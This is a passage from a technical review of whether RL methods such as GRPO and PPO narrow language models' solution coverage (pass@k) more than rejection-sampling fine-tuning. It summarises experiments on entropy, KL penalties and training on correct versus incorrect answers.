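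GRPO gets no gradient from a group in which every answer is wrong, so it neither directly rewards those answers nor corrects them. In Zhou's account, the harm comes from updates on other problems, which change the same weights and make the model more certain of its usual answers. The rare correct answer may then become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it. Zhou models the end result by assuming that the model becomes always right on problems above some threshold of base success and always wrong on those below it. If a problem with a 1% base success rate is below the threshold, its pass@256 falls from 0.92 to zero. Zhou does not claim that GRPO must produce this outcome.

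Yang's locked problems look like examples of this outcome. But a threshold on base success rate cannot be the full explanation, because the base model in ProRL had the same success rate on two AIME problems, and after training it could still solve one but not the other.

Zhou tested this account by training Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, with both standard GRPO and a modified version. If the frozen base model fails a problem in all eight attempts, the modified version uses a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the base model on that problem. It uses standard GRPO on the rest. The results below are averages over three runs.

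| Omni-MATH test set | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the selective penalty | 29.0% | 73.0% |

On a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and the modified version lost 91. These counts may be unreliable, because another table lists only 201 losses for GRPO over "all" problems, though that table may cover a different set.

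One control fits the account less well. GRPO training without the unsolved problems gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary GRPO. If all the harm came from updates on easier problems, removing the hard ones should not have helped. This was a single run, but it suggests that the occasional updates on hard problems cause some of the harm.

### The claim that RLVR cannot widen coverage

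Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at some values of k while lowering it at others, but cannot raise it at every k. This follows from the assumptions of Liu's model, mainly that the strategies and their success rates are fixed. Liu did not train a language model, and a real one may get better at carrying out a strategy as well as choosing it more often.

Wang and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence of such improvement. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time. At 70% per step, it solves the problem about 17% of the time. After GRPO on single operations, the model reliably solved 22.6% of the longer test problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Whether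 it is one depends partly on the definition, since 128 failures do not rule out a small chance of success. The gain in coverage is still large at any practical k, and it would be impossible under Liu's fixed success rates.

Zhou's modified GRPO also scored above the base model at every k up to 256. Liu replies that the loss may appear only beyond the largest k that Zhou measured. No finite evaluation could refute this, so the claim about the whole curve is hard to test. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that trains on problems the greedy answer gets wrong and penalises forgetting the base model's answers. It also scored above the base model at the largest k they measured in nine of twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

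### Which arguments apply to RFT

These papers make their arguments about RLVR, so extending them to RFT is an inference. The extension is straightforward in Liu's model, where pooled single-round RFT trains the model to use each strategy as often as it appears among the accepted answers. Each strategy's new share is its old share times its average success rate, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Strategies with above-average success rates gain share and the others lose it, as under RLVR. The next table applies this to the example with strategies A and B.

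| Training | B's share | Success on problem 3 | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 4.0% | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| RFT, one round | 9.3% | 0.93% | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| RFT, two rounds | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| RFT, one round, equal numbers of answers per problem | 38% | 3.8% | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| RLVR, as in the earlier table | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.43 | 0.69 |

With one round of RFT, B's share stops at 9.3% however long the fine-tuning lasts, because the data is fixed, whereas continued RLVR drives it towards zero. With only two strategies, models with the same pass@1 have the same mixture and therefore the same coverage, so RFT keeps more coverage here only because it gains less accuracy. Balancing the problems preserves nearly all the coverage but eliminates most of the accuracy gain.

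A real model can use different strategies for different problems, at least to some extent, which could favour RFT. *Ray Interference* (2019), a study of reinforcement learning, attributes winner-take-all behaviour to two conditions: improvement on one task harms another, and better performance on a task produces more useful training data for it. Single-round RFT meets the first condition but not the second, because its training pool is fixed. As long as that pool contains correct answers to problem 3, later passes can restore the success rate on that problem after other updates have lowered it.

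Missing a rare success affects RFT and GRPO differently. If a problem has a 1% success rate, RFT with 192 samples finds no correct answer about 15% of the time, and then never trains on that problem. GRPO with groups of eight would need to visit the problem 24 times to draw as many samples, and by then updates on other problems may have made success rarer or more common. GRPO also gives a lone success more weight than pooled RFT does. The success rate on a problem missing from RFT's pool can also fall, because fine-tuning on the other answers changes the weights it depends on.

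## Direct comparisons with the same base model

In theory, either method could preserve more coverage, so settling the question requires experiments that train both from the same base model and then sample each resulting model many times. Only a few such experiments exist. The closest, by Chaudhry, found that RFT kept no more coverage than GRPO. Yang found that a fine-tuned model kept more coverage than four GRPO models, but that model had learned from reference solutions rather than its own answers. In an older comparison of expert iteration with PPO, some results favor each method.

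### RFT and GRPO on the same counting puzzles

Chaudhry's puzzles start from a range of integers, apply a few filters and transformations, and end with a question about the numbers that remain. In one hard puzzle, a model has to find the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse the digits of each square and give the median.

Chaudhry gave the base model eight attempts at each puzzle and labeled puzzles with at least six correct answers easy, those with at most one hard, and the rest medium. One training set holds 100 easy puzzles and another a mixture of 100, about a third from each level. A third set, which Chaudhry calls curated, keeps the 73 puzzles in the mixture that the base model solved at least once but not all eight times. Those are the puzzles that would give GRPO a gradient at the start of training.

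Both methods used the same prompts, verifier and limit of 4,352 tokens per answer. Each trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights frozen. On the easy and mixed sets, each method had 19,200 samples. On the curated set, RFT had 14,016 samples and GRPO had 19,200.

The tuning favoured RFT, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for it on each prompt set and kept the one with the best greedy accuracy on validation puzzles. GRPO used a single recipe from an earlier paper and no KL penalty. Each method was run on each prompt set with three random seeds.

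GRPO still had higher greedy accuracy on 300 test puzzles, by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. The next table gives results for samples at temperature 1, averaged over seeds. Mean@8, an estimate of pass@1, is the average accuracy of eight samples per puzzle on all 300 test puzzles. Pass@8 and pass@64 cover only the first 100.

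| Model | mean@8 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy prompts | 53.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated prompts | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Iterated RFT, curated prompts | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 70.1% | 87.4% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 77.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
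| GRPO, reward for format only | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 33.6% | 74.7% | 91.0% |

At k = 64, RFT has no coverage advantage over GRPO on any prompt set. The two methods tie on the mixed set, and GRPO leads by 1.7 points on the easy set and 1.4 on the curated set, less than two puzzles out of 100 in each case. At k = 8, GRPO leads by 4 to 10 points. Every RFT and GRPO model trained on correctness is above the base model at k = 8 and below it at k = 64, the same kind of crossing that Yue and colleagues found for released models.

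The comparison puts GRPO at a disadvantage because the GRPO models had gained much more accuracy over the base model, with a mean@8 17 to 25 points higher than that of the single-round RFT models on the same prompts. Chaudhry evaluated only the last step of each run, so there is no GRPO checkpoint with a mean@8 of about 54% to compare with the RFT models. Coverage fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' long GRPO run, so an earlier checkpoint from Chaudhry's runs would probably have kept at least as much coverage as the final one.

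The token limit also did not cause the tie by lowering RFT's score. GRPO models write longer answers, and up to 10.3% of their greedy answers to the test puzzles reached the limit in a single run, compared with at most 3.3% for RFT. If anything, the limit cut off some GRPO answers that would have been correct.

### How much 100 puzzles can show

The pass@64 figures are too noisy to rank the methods. Even the largest fall for a model trained on correctness, from 98 puzzles to 94, could be due to chance in a single run. If four puzzles went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125. If two models had different outcomes on 4% of the puzzles, detecting a true gap of 1.7 percentage points with 80% power would take about 1,100 puzzles.

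Every trained model scores below the base model, but these results are not independent evidence of a decline, because all the models are compared with the same 64 base-model samples per puzzle. If the base model was lucky on two puzzles, every comparison shifts by two points. Chaudhry treats the GRPO models' shortfall as within the uncertainty of the test, which seems right.

The base model also solves 98 of the puzzles, which leaves almost no room for a trained model to gain, and few of the puzzles can have success rates low enough for losses to show. Chaudhry had a harder set of 200 puzzles, with longer ranges and more steps, on which the base model's mean@8 is only 17.3%, but measured pass@k only on the easier test. Pass@64 on the harder set would have been more informative, though the token limit would also have been a serious problem there, since GRPO models reached it in 20% to 55%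 of their greedy answers.

A tie at k = 64 also says little about k = 1,000, and Chaudhry did not measure solution diversity.

### A weak version of RFT

Single-round RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy. The base model scored 67.3%, and the RFT models averaged 65.9% on the easy set, 69.6% on the mixed set and 66.9% on the curated set. Accuracy at temperature 1 rose, but much of that gain could come from better-formatted answers. For one of the controls in the table, Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer within the token limit, whether or not it was correct. That model's mean@8 reached 60.3%, higher than any RFT model's, while its greedy accuracy dropped to 63.7%.

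This makes the coverage result look worse for RFT. The RFT models' pass@64 is no higher than that of GRPO models whose accuracy had improved far more, even though a model that had learned little beyond formatting should have kept nearly everything the base model could do.

The other control gave rewards at random. Its pass@64 was the lowest in the table at 91.0%, so training on rewards unrelated to correctness can still reduce coverage. Its mean@8 also fell, to 33.6%, which looks more like a general loss of ability than a concentration on a few solutions. Each control was run only once.

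RFT might do better with a different recipe. Chaudhry put no cap on the number of correct answers per prompt, so the hard puzzles carried little weight. The search over settings also used greedy accuracy as its criterion, which doesn't necessarily favour settings that keep coverage. For the easy prompts, this led to eight epochs, the longest option, and that model has the lowest pass@64 of any model trained on correctness. The gaps are small, though, so this may be a coincidence.

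Three rounds of iterated RFT raised greedy accuracy on the curated set by 3.2 points over single-round RFT, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO. Pass@64 was 96.7%, compared with 95.3% after a single round, so the extra rounds caused no visible loss of coverage. The iterated runs also used more training steps and examples, and re-evaluating one model on a different machine could change its greedy accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry did not try per-step RFT, which came much closer to GRPO's accuracy in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues.

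The result covers one family of synthetic puzzles, one 4-billion-parameter model and at most 100 training prompts, but this is the only one of these experiments in which RFT and GRPO started from the same weights, used the same prompts and drew the same number of samples. GRPO did not reduce coverage more than RFT on these puzzles, although the forward-KL argument suggests that GRPO without a KL penalty is the riskier choice.

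### Yang's controlled runs, measured to k = 4,096

Yang, whose audit of public checkpoints found few statistically significant crossovers, also trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 mathematics problems. Three of these had groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers, respectively, and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), while the fourth had groups of 4 and a weaker penalty (β = 0.0001). The fifth used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has the same next-token loss as RFT, for three epochs.

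Yang sampled much more heavily than Chaudhry, assembling 3,000 new problems and drawing 256 answers per problem from each model. For the 700 problems that at least one model solved eight times or fewer, Yang drew 4,096 fresh answers per model. Every model solved the other 2,300 often enough that more sampling could not noticeably change the comparison. The table gives the results relative to the base model, with Yang's proportions converted into numbers of problems.

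| Model | Falls behind the base model at | Difference at k = 4,096, out of 3,000 problems | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | k = 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | k = 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | k = 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | k = 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| SFT | never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

The SFT model has a higher pass@k than the base model at every k, and the band for the difference excludes zero throughout. The evidence for a loss under GRPO is weaker. All four estimates turn negative near k = 200 and remain negative, but Yang's band supports a crossover only for the model trained with groups of eight, somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791. By k = 4,096, even that model's band includes zero again.

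At k = 64, where Chaudhry stopped, every GRPO model in Yang matched or beat the base model. The losses at larger k could not have been predicted from fewer samples. Yang fitted a statistical model to the first 256 answers per problem and used it to predict the results at k = 4,096. It predicted that the SFT model would be slightly behind the base model and the GRPO model with groups of 4 would be ahead, but later sampling found the SFT model ahead and the GRPO model behind. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still solve it within 4,096 attempts, and the first 256 answers don't show which problems those are. Extrapolating Chaudhry's curves past k = 64 would therefore be unreliable.

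Making the KL penalty ten times weaker barely changed where the curve crossed (k = 216 instead of 214). That fits the earlier calculation, in which a penalty of 0.001 already gave very little incentive to keep a rare solution.

### Why the SFT result does not settle the question

Yang's SFT model was trained on reference solutions, which came with 1,405 of the 8,000 problems, rather than on the base model's own answers, so it is not an RFT model. One passage in Yang's appendix describes the model as fine-tuned on rejection-sampled answers, but that conflicts with the descriptions of the training data and with the count of 1,405 problems.

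Reference solutions can teach a model approaches that it would almost never have sampled. One test problem asks for the guarantee given by Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on probabilities. The base model found the bound in 1 of 256 attempts and the SFT model in 39, but none of the four GRPO models found it. More than 80% of the GRPO models' answers instead used a normal approximation, which was the base model's most common mistake. RFT might have done no better than GRPO at learning such a derivation, since its pool would often contain no correct answer to a problem that the base model solves so rarely.

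The runs differ in other ways too. GRPO could use all 8,000 problems, while SFT could use only those 1,405. The SFT model changed less. Its pass@1 rose by about 12 points, compared with about 23 for GRPO with groups of eight, so some of its extra coverage may reflect lighter training.

Yang also counted the distinct final answers each model gave per problem, on a separate set of 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each. The base model averaged 18.2 distinct answers, the SFT model 8.6, and the GRPO models between 4.0 and 4.4. The most common answer made up 51% of the base model's attempts, 69% of the SFT model's, and 83% to 85% of the GRPO models'.

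These figures count distinct final answers, including wrong ones, rather than distinct solutions. A problem normally has only one correct final answer, so a model that solved every problem by ten different methods would average one distinct answer. The more accurate GRPO models should therefore score lower even if they had lost no solutions. The count does show that GRPO makes a model give the same answer more often, which does harm when that answer is wrong. On seven of the 1,000 problems, the base model and the SFT model both succeeded at least once, while all four GRPO models failed every time.

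The experiment did not include an RFT model trained on the same 8,000 problems. Adding one to the existing setup would have removed most of these doubts and made the test decisive.

### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) made the earliest of these comparisons in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. Their expert iteration is a form of iterated RFT that samples 96 answers per question in each round and restarts from the pretrained weights every time. For PPO, they used the verifier's score as the reward and added a KL penalty of 0.05, which they found necessary to stop the model from collapsing.

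The GSM8K comparison covers two starting points, a model already fine-tuned on human solutions and the pretrained model with two worked examples in its prompt. The SVAMP comparison uses only the second. The table gives greedy accuracy and pass@96.

| Setting | Greedy: start | Expert iteration | PPO | pass@96: start | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K after human solutions, 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% | 72% | 80% | 77% |
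| GSM8K after human solutions, 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% | 84% | 88% | 85% |
| GSM8K from pretrained, 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% | 22% | 45% | 50% |
| GSM8K from pretrained, 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% | 27% | 83% | 83% |
| SVAMP from pretrained, 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% | 30% | 70% | 72% |
| SVAMP from pretrained, 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% | 36% | 93% | 89% |

Expert iteration has the higher pass@96 in three rows and PPO in two, with one tie. Neither method lowers pass@96 below its starting value. Later work found losses at large k, but k = 96 is not very large, and the starting models here were much weaker.

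The two GSM8K rows from the pretrained model are the most useful because the methods reached almost the same greedy accuracy in them. PPO had five points more coverage at 7 billion parameters, and the two methods tied at 13 billion. The 7-billion-parameter SVAMP row is more surprising, because PPO was 14 points behind in greedy accuracy but still two points ahead in pass@96. One might have expected this pattern from RFT if RFT traded accuracy for coverage.

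Expert iteration's lead after fine-tuning on human solutions may have little to do with the algorithm. PPO continued from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so it started with any loss of diversity from that fine-tuning. Expert iteration used the checkpoint only to produce samples and trained the pretrained model on them. Havrilla and colleagues tested a shorter fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters. Training on the human solutions for two epochs instead of four lowered accuracy from 41% to 36% but raised pass@96 from 72% to 76%. PPO from the two-epoch model reached a pass@96 of 80%, the same as expert iteration, although its greedy accuracy of 43% was still lower than expert iteration's.

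The same test complicates the case for training on fixed data. Two more epochs on a static set of human solutions lowered pass@96 by four points and cut the number of distinct correct solutions per training question from 3.7 to 2.9, out of 96 samples. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that expert iteration and PPO both avoid these losses because they generate new and more varied examples during training. In the forward-KL argument, a fixed pool protects rare solutions. Both claims can be true if the pool is large and varied, as RFT's may be, but a model is more likely to memorise a small pool.

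Starting from a model fine-tuned on human solutions, PPO peaked at around 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Havrilla and colleagues suspected that most of the extra samples were unnecessary. When they cut expert iteration from the pretrained model to four samples per question, it needed about as many samples in total as PPO and ended only a few points lower in accuracy.

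### Small models, composed skills and formal proofs

*Echo Chamber* (2025) compares expert iteration with PPO on 150-million-parameter models pretrained on a known mixture of mathematics datasets. Expert iteration was consistently less accurate and moved more slowly towards a single dominant answer format. The paper tentatively attributes the slower shift to restarting from the base model in every round, which it suggests could help preserve diversity. However, the comparison is confounded, because a method that learns less should also narrow the model less.

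Reinforcement learning could also achieve higher coverage by adding new solutions, even if it lost some old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model which has mastered separate skills can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. They report that next-token training on the same data produced none of the effects they found. According to a summary accompanying the paper, the gap in pass@k may shrink on easy problems but widens sharply on difficult ones. If this holds more generally, coverage may depend on the solutions each method adds as well as on how many of the base model's solutions it keeps.

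The effect seems to depend on the model's earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested composition on chains of small algebra problems over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without those examples, it did not improve performance, although the model could already solve the individual problems. The paper notes but does not resolve the tension with Lifan Yuan and colleagues' result.

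Formal theorem proving should suit this comparison because researchers routinely sample many attempts per theorem and a proof assistant checks every step, so a lucky guess at a final number cannot count as a solution. But *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes general reinforcement-learning algorithms as relatively underexplored in this field compared with expert iteration.

The result most favourable to RFT comes from *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to shorten Lean proofs and measures how much shorter the best of k attempts is. Expert iteration did better at k = 32, and reinforcement learning did better at k = 1. During GRPO training, the result at k = 1 slowly rose to the level where k = 32 had started, while the result at k = 32 barely improved. This is the trade-off expected from the mass-covering argument.

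The proof-shortening result does not transfer easily to problems with a yes-or-no verifier, though. In proof shortening, a shorter valid proof earns a higher reward, so maximising the average reward directly favours shorter proofs. When all correct answers earn 1, the reward does not favour one correct answer over another. The result also measures proof length, not the number of theorems proved.

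*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports pass@k on theorems for a prover built with expert iteration followed by a GRPO-based stage. Late in both stages, pass@1 rose while pass@k at larger k, such as 32, fell. In both, the remedy was to average the trained weights with the weights that training had started from. Because one stage followed the other, comparing the sizes of the two drops doesn't show which method is worse. But the drop during expert iteration is evidence that fine-tuning on verified samples can also lower pass@k at larger k.

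### What each comparison held equal

The next table summarizes the three main experiments. Accuracy means mean@8 for Chaudhry, pass@1 for Yang and greedy accuracy for Havrilla and colleagues. Chaudhry's easy and mixed sets are the most closely matched in data and sampling, and Havrilla and colleagues' GSM8K runs from the pretrained model are the most closely matched in accuracy. Fine-tuning on filtered samples does not end with more coverage than reinforcement learning in either case. None of the three experiments both matches accuracy closely and samples beyond k = 100.

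| Comparison | Same starting weights | Same training problems | Same number of samples | Fine-tuning on sampled answers only | Difference in accuracy | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, easy and mixed sets | yes | yes | yes | yes | GRPO ahead by 17–23 points | 64 |
| Chaudhry, curated set, single-round RFT | yes | yes | no | yes | GRPO ahead by 25 points | 64 |
| Chaudhry, curated set, iterated RFT | yes | yes | no | yes | GRPO ahead by 18 points | 64 |
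| Yang, SFT and GRPO with groups of 8 | yes | no | no | no | GRPO ahead by 11 points | 4,096 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K after human solutions | no | yes | no | yes | expert iteration ahead by 2–4 points | 96 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, GSM8K from pretrained | yes | yes | no | yes | PPO ahead by 1 point | 96 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, SVAMP from pretrained | yes | yes | no | yes | expert iteration ahead by 14–18 points | 96 |

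## Experiments that separate correct from incorrect samples

The comparisons so far changed several parts of training at once, so they cannot show which one affects coverage. The treatment of incorrect answers is the easiest to isolate, because RFT discards them while GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. Several groups have varied only this treatment in on-policy training. When the model trains only on correct answers, entropy falls faster, and in the largest test, coverage also falls.

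### Per-step RFT against GRPO and PPO

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from a set of about 860,000. They compared GRPO and PPO with RAFT, a form of per-step RFT, and with RAFT++, which adds ratio weighting and clipping. RAFT++ still differs from GRPO mainly because it gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and ignores incorrect answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce is the basic policy gradient with a reward of +1 or −1.

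| Method | Trains on incorrect answers | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO leads RAFT++ by less than a point on both models, and RAFT++ beats PPO and Reinforce. So training on failures does not automatically raise accuracy.

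RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down around iteration 100, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Entropy also fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and the slowdown came after entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a low-entropy model rarely produces new lines of reasoning and so has less to learn from.

They tested this explanation by loosening the upper clipping bound. With the usual bound, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% since sampling. A token at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it, so the bound mostly limits increases for rare tokens. Raising the limit to 28% on the Llama model kept entropy steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training. The result fits the explanation, but a looser bound also permits larger updates, which could help for other reasons.

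None of this establishes a loss of coverage without pass@k results at larger k. It also provides little evidence about single-round RFT, because all of that method's samples come from the base model.

A further experiment on Llama shows that training on some incorrect samples can do harm. Dropping the problems on which all four answers were wrong improved Reinforce's training reward more than any other single change, while dropping those with four correct answers did little. GRPO drops both kinds automatically. Suqin Yuan and colleagues found that training only on all-wrong groups raised pass@256. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could hold because training reward measures success on single attempts, which a method can lower while raising coverage. The two experiments also used different models.

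### Training on only one kind of answer

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) report the missing pass@k figures in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight answers per problem in each batch. One run used only the correct answers, with a loss of the same form as RAFT++'s, and another used only the incorrect ones. PPO and GRPO used both. The next table gives results from 256 samples per test problem at temperature 0.6.

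| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
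| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |

The MATH columns matter most because that test set has 5,000 problems, while the other two have 30 and 40. Training on correct answers alone lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points, or about 285 problems. GRPO lowered it by 1.4 points and PPO by 0.6. The base model already beat the correct-only model at k = 4, but did not beat the GRPO model until k = 16.

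Heavier training cannot explain the gap, because the correct-only model also had the lowest pass@1 of the four trained models on MATH. The methods in Chaudhry's comparison, by contrast, differed widely in accuracy.

The KL penalty is also an unlikely explanation. PPO and GRPO used a weak penalty (β = 0.001), and the correct-only and incorrect-only runs used none, yet the incorrect-only run still matched the base model's coverage on MATH.

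Some of the lost coverage may come from overtraining on easy problems, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Correct-only training gives these problems more weight than GRPO does, because it keeps using them even when all eight answers are correct.

The training methods ranked in the same order by entropy as by coverage. Entropy fell quickly when training used only correct answers, stayed near the base model's level when it used only incorrect answers, and ended in between under PPO and GRPO.

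Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Correct-only training did not improve this model and clearly lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. GRPO and incorrect-only training both raised accuracy to nearly the level of the long-reasoning mode. Their pass@64 on MATH was almost the same, 98.2% for GRPO and 98.0% for incorrect-only training, so also training on correct answers did not visibly lower pass@64 here.

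When the model trained on failures alone, its performance declined after hundreds of gradient steps. Including correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline. This mixture reached 76.6% pass@1 and 96.7% pass@256 on MATH, matching PPO at pass@1 and slightly exceeding it at pass@256.

### What one update does to a token

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by looking at a single token. Let π_v be the probability of each possible next token v. If the model samples token s, training changes the softmax scores in proportion to

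- 1 − π_s for the sampled token and −π_v for every other token, if the answer was correct;
- −(1 − π_s) for the sampled token and +π_v for every other token, if the answer was incorrect.

Rewarding a token therefore takes probability from all the others, including those that would have led to another correct solution. Penalising a token spreads its probability over the rest, and the likelier ones gain most. (The published formulas have an extra factor of π_s, which the ratio weighting cancels at the first step on a batch.)

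The running example shows the size of these changes. Suppose the first token decides which route the model takes, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 for the three correct solutions and 0.60 for a single wrong route. The last column gives the change in the log ratio of the first correct solution's probability to the second's.

| Sampled route | First | Second | Third | Wrong | Log ratio, first to second |
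|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, rewarded | +0.70 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.60 | +0.78 |
| Second, rewarded | −0.30 | +0.92 | −0.02 | −0.60 | −1.22 |
| Third, rewarded | −0.30 | −0.08 | +0.98 | −0.60 | −0.22 |
| Wrong, penalised | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.40 | +0.22 |

Penalising the wrong route makes all three correct solutions more likely, whereas rewarding one of them makes the other two less likely. However, the penalty raises the score of the first, common solution more than that of the second, rare one, so the common solution still becomes more likely relative to the rare one.

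Subtracting a constant from every mark doesn't change the expected update, so the two kinds of training are identical on average. In this example, both move the log ratio by an average of 0.132 per sample. The token-level account describes individual updates correctly, but it cannot by itself explain why the trained models differ so much.

Noise is a plausible reason. Correct-only training shifts the balance between solutions according to which one the model happened to sample, and solutions lost by chance are hard to recover. The standard deviation of the change in the log ratio is 0.53 per sample when training on correct answers only and 0.11 on incorrect answers only. It is 0.31 when training on both with the success rate of 0.40 subtracted from every reward, as GRPO does before dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

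The order of the noise levels matches the order of entropy and coverage in the experiments, and Huang and colleagues found that noise alone can lower entropy. But Zhu and colleagues did not test whether noise explains the differences between the methods. Their runs also took several gradient steps on each batch and clipped the updates, and either choice could make the methods behave differently.

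### Removing failures from GRPO

A second test computes advantages as in GRPO but updates the model on only some of the tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. One version used only tokens with an advantage of zero or more, which come from correct answers or from groups that give no gradient. Another used only tokens with an advantage of zero or less.

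This version of correct-only training keeps GRPO's advantages, so it gives less weight to easy problems than the version Zhu and colleagues used. For large groups, a problem with a 10% success rate gets about nine times the weight of one with a 90% success rate. If overtraining on easy problems were the main cause of lost coverage, correct-only training should do relatively well here.

Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem at temperature 1. For five mathematics benchmarks, the table shows how many problems each model solved at least once, calculated from their percentages. The last column shows the average pass@64 on a programming benchmark and an instruction-following test.

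| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy, mathematics | Mathematics problems solved, out of 872 | pass@64 outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 20.4% | 707 | 55.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 732 | 53.2% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 677 | 52.5% |
| Advantage of zero or more only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 679 | 52.5% |
| Advantage of zero or less only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 726 | 44.3% |

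The GRPO run with four updates per batch appears to be the right comparison for the two restricted versions. Over all 872 problems, the correct-only version solves 679 and GRPO solves 677. GRPO has the higher average pass@64, at 71.3% against 67.7%, but Jin and colleagues weight the five benchmarks equally, and the gap comes entirely from seven problems on the two AIME tests. Removing the incorrect samples made little difference to coverage here, perhaps because GRPO's entropy had already fallen almost as far as the correct-only version's.

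GRPO solved 55 fewer problems with four updates per batch than with one. The extra updates use older samples and also add training, so either could explain the drop. The number of updates per batch therefore matters in any comparison between GRPO and RFT. Correct-only training would look much worse if the run with one update per batch were the proper baseline.

Training on failures alone kept coverage high in mathematics, as it did for Zhu and colleagues, but not elsewhere. Outside mathematics, it lowered pass@64 by 11 points from the base model, while GRPO lowered it by about three. Training on failures lowered pass@64 most on the instruction-following test, from 80.5% to 62.1%.

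In these experiments, entropy tracked the variety of the wording more closely than it tracked pass@64. Its average correlation with a count of distinct word sequences was about 0.88. Its correlation with pass@64 was between 0.46 and 0.59 on three of the mathematics benchmarks, 0.25 or lower on the two AIME tests, and negative on both tests outside mathematics. The faster fall in entropy under RAFT++ is therefore weak evidence of a loss of coverage.

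When Jin and colleagues raised GRPO's upper clipping bound from 20% to 28%, entropy rose and the model solved 718 of the 872 problems. So GRPO can keep more coverage without changing which answers it trains on.

### Dropping the likeliest correct answers

If rewarding common solutions narrows the model, it may help to reward them less often. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, left some correct answers out of GRPO's updates. They estimate the effect of each answer on entropy as

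h = A (s − s̄) / G

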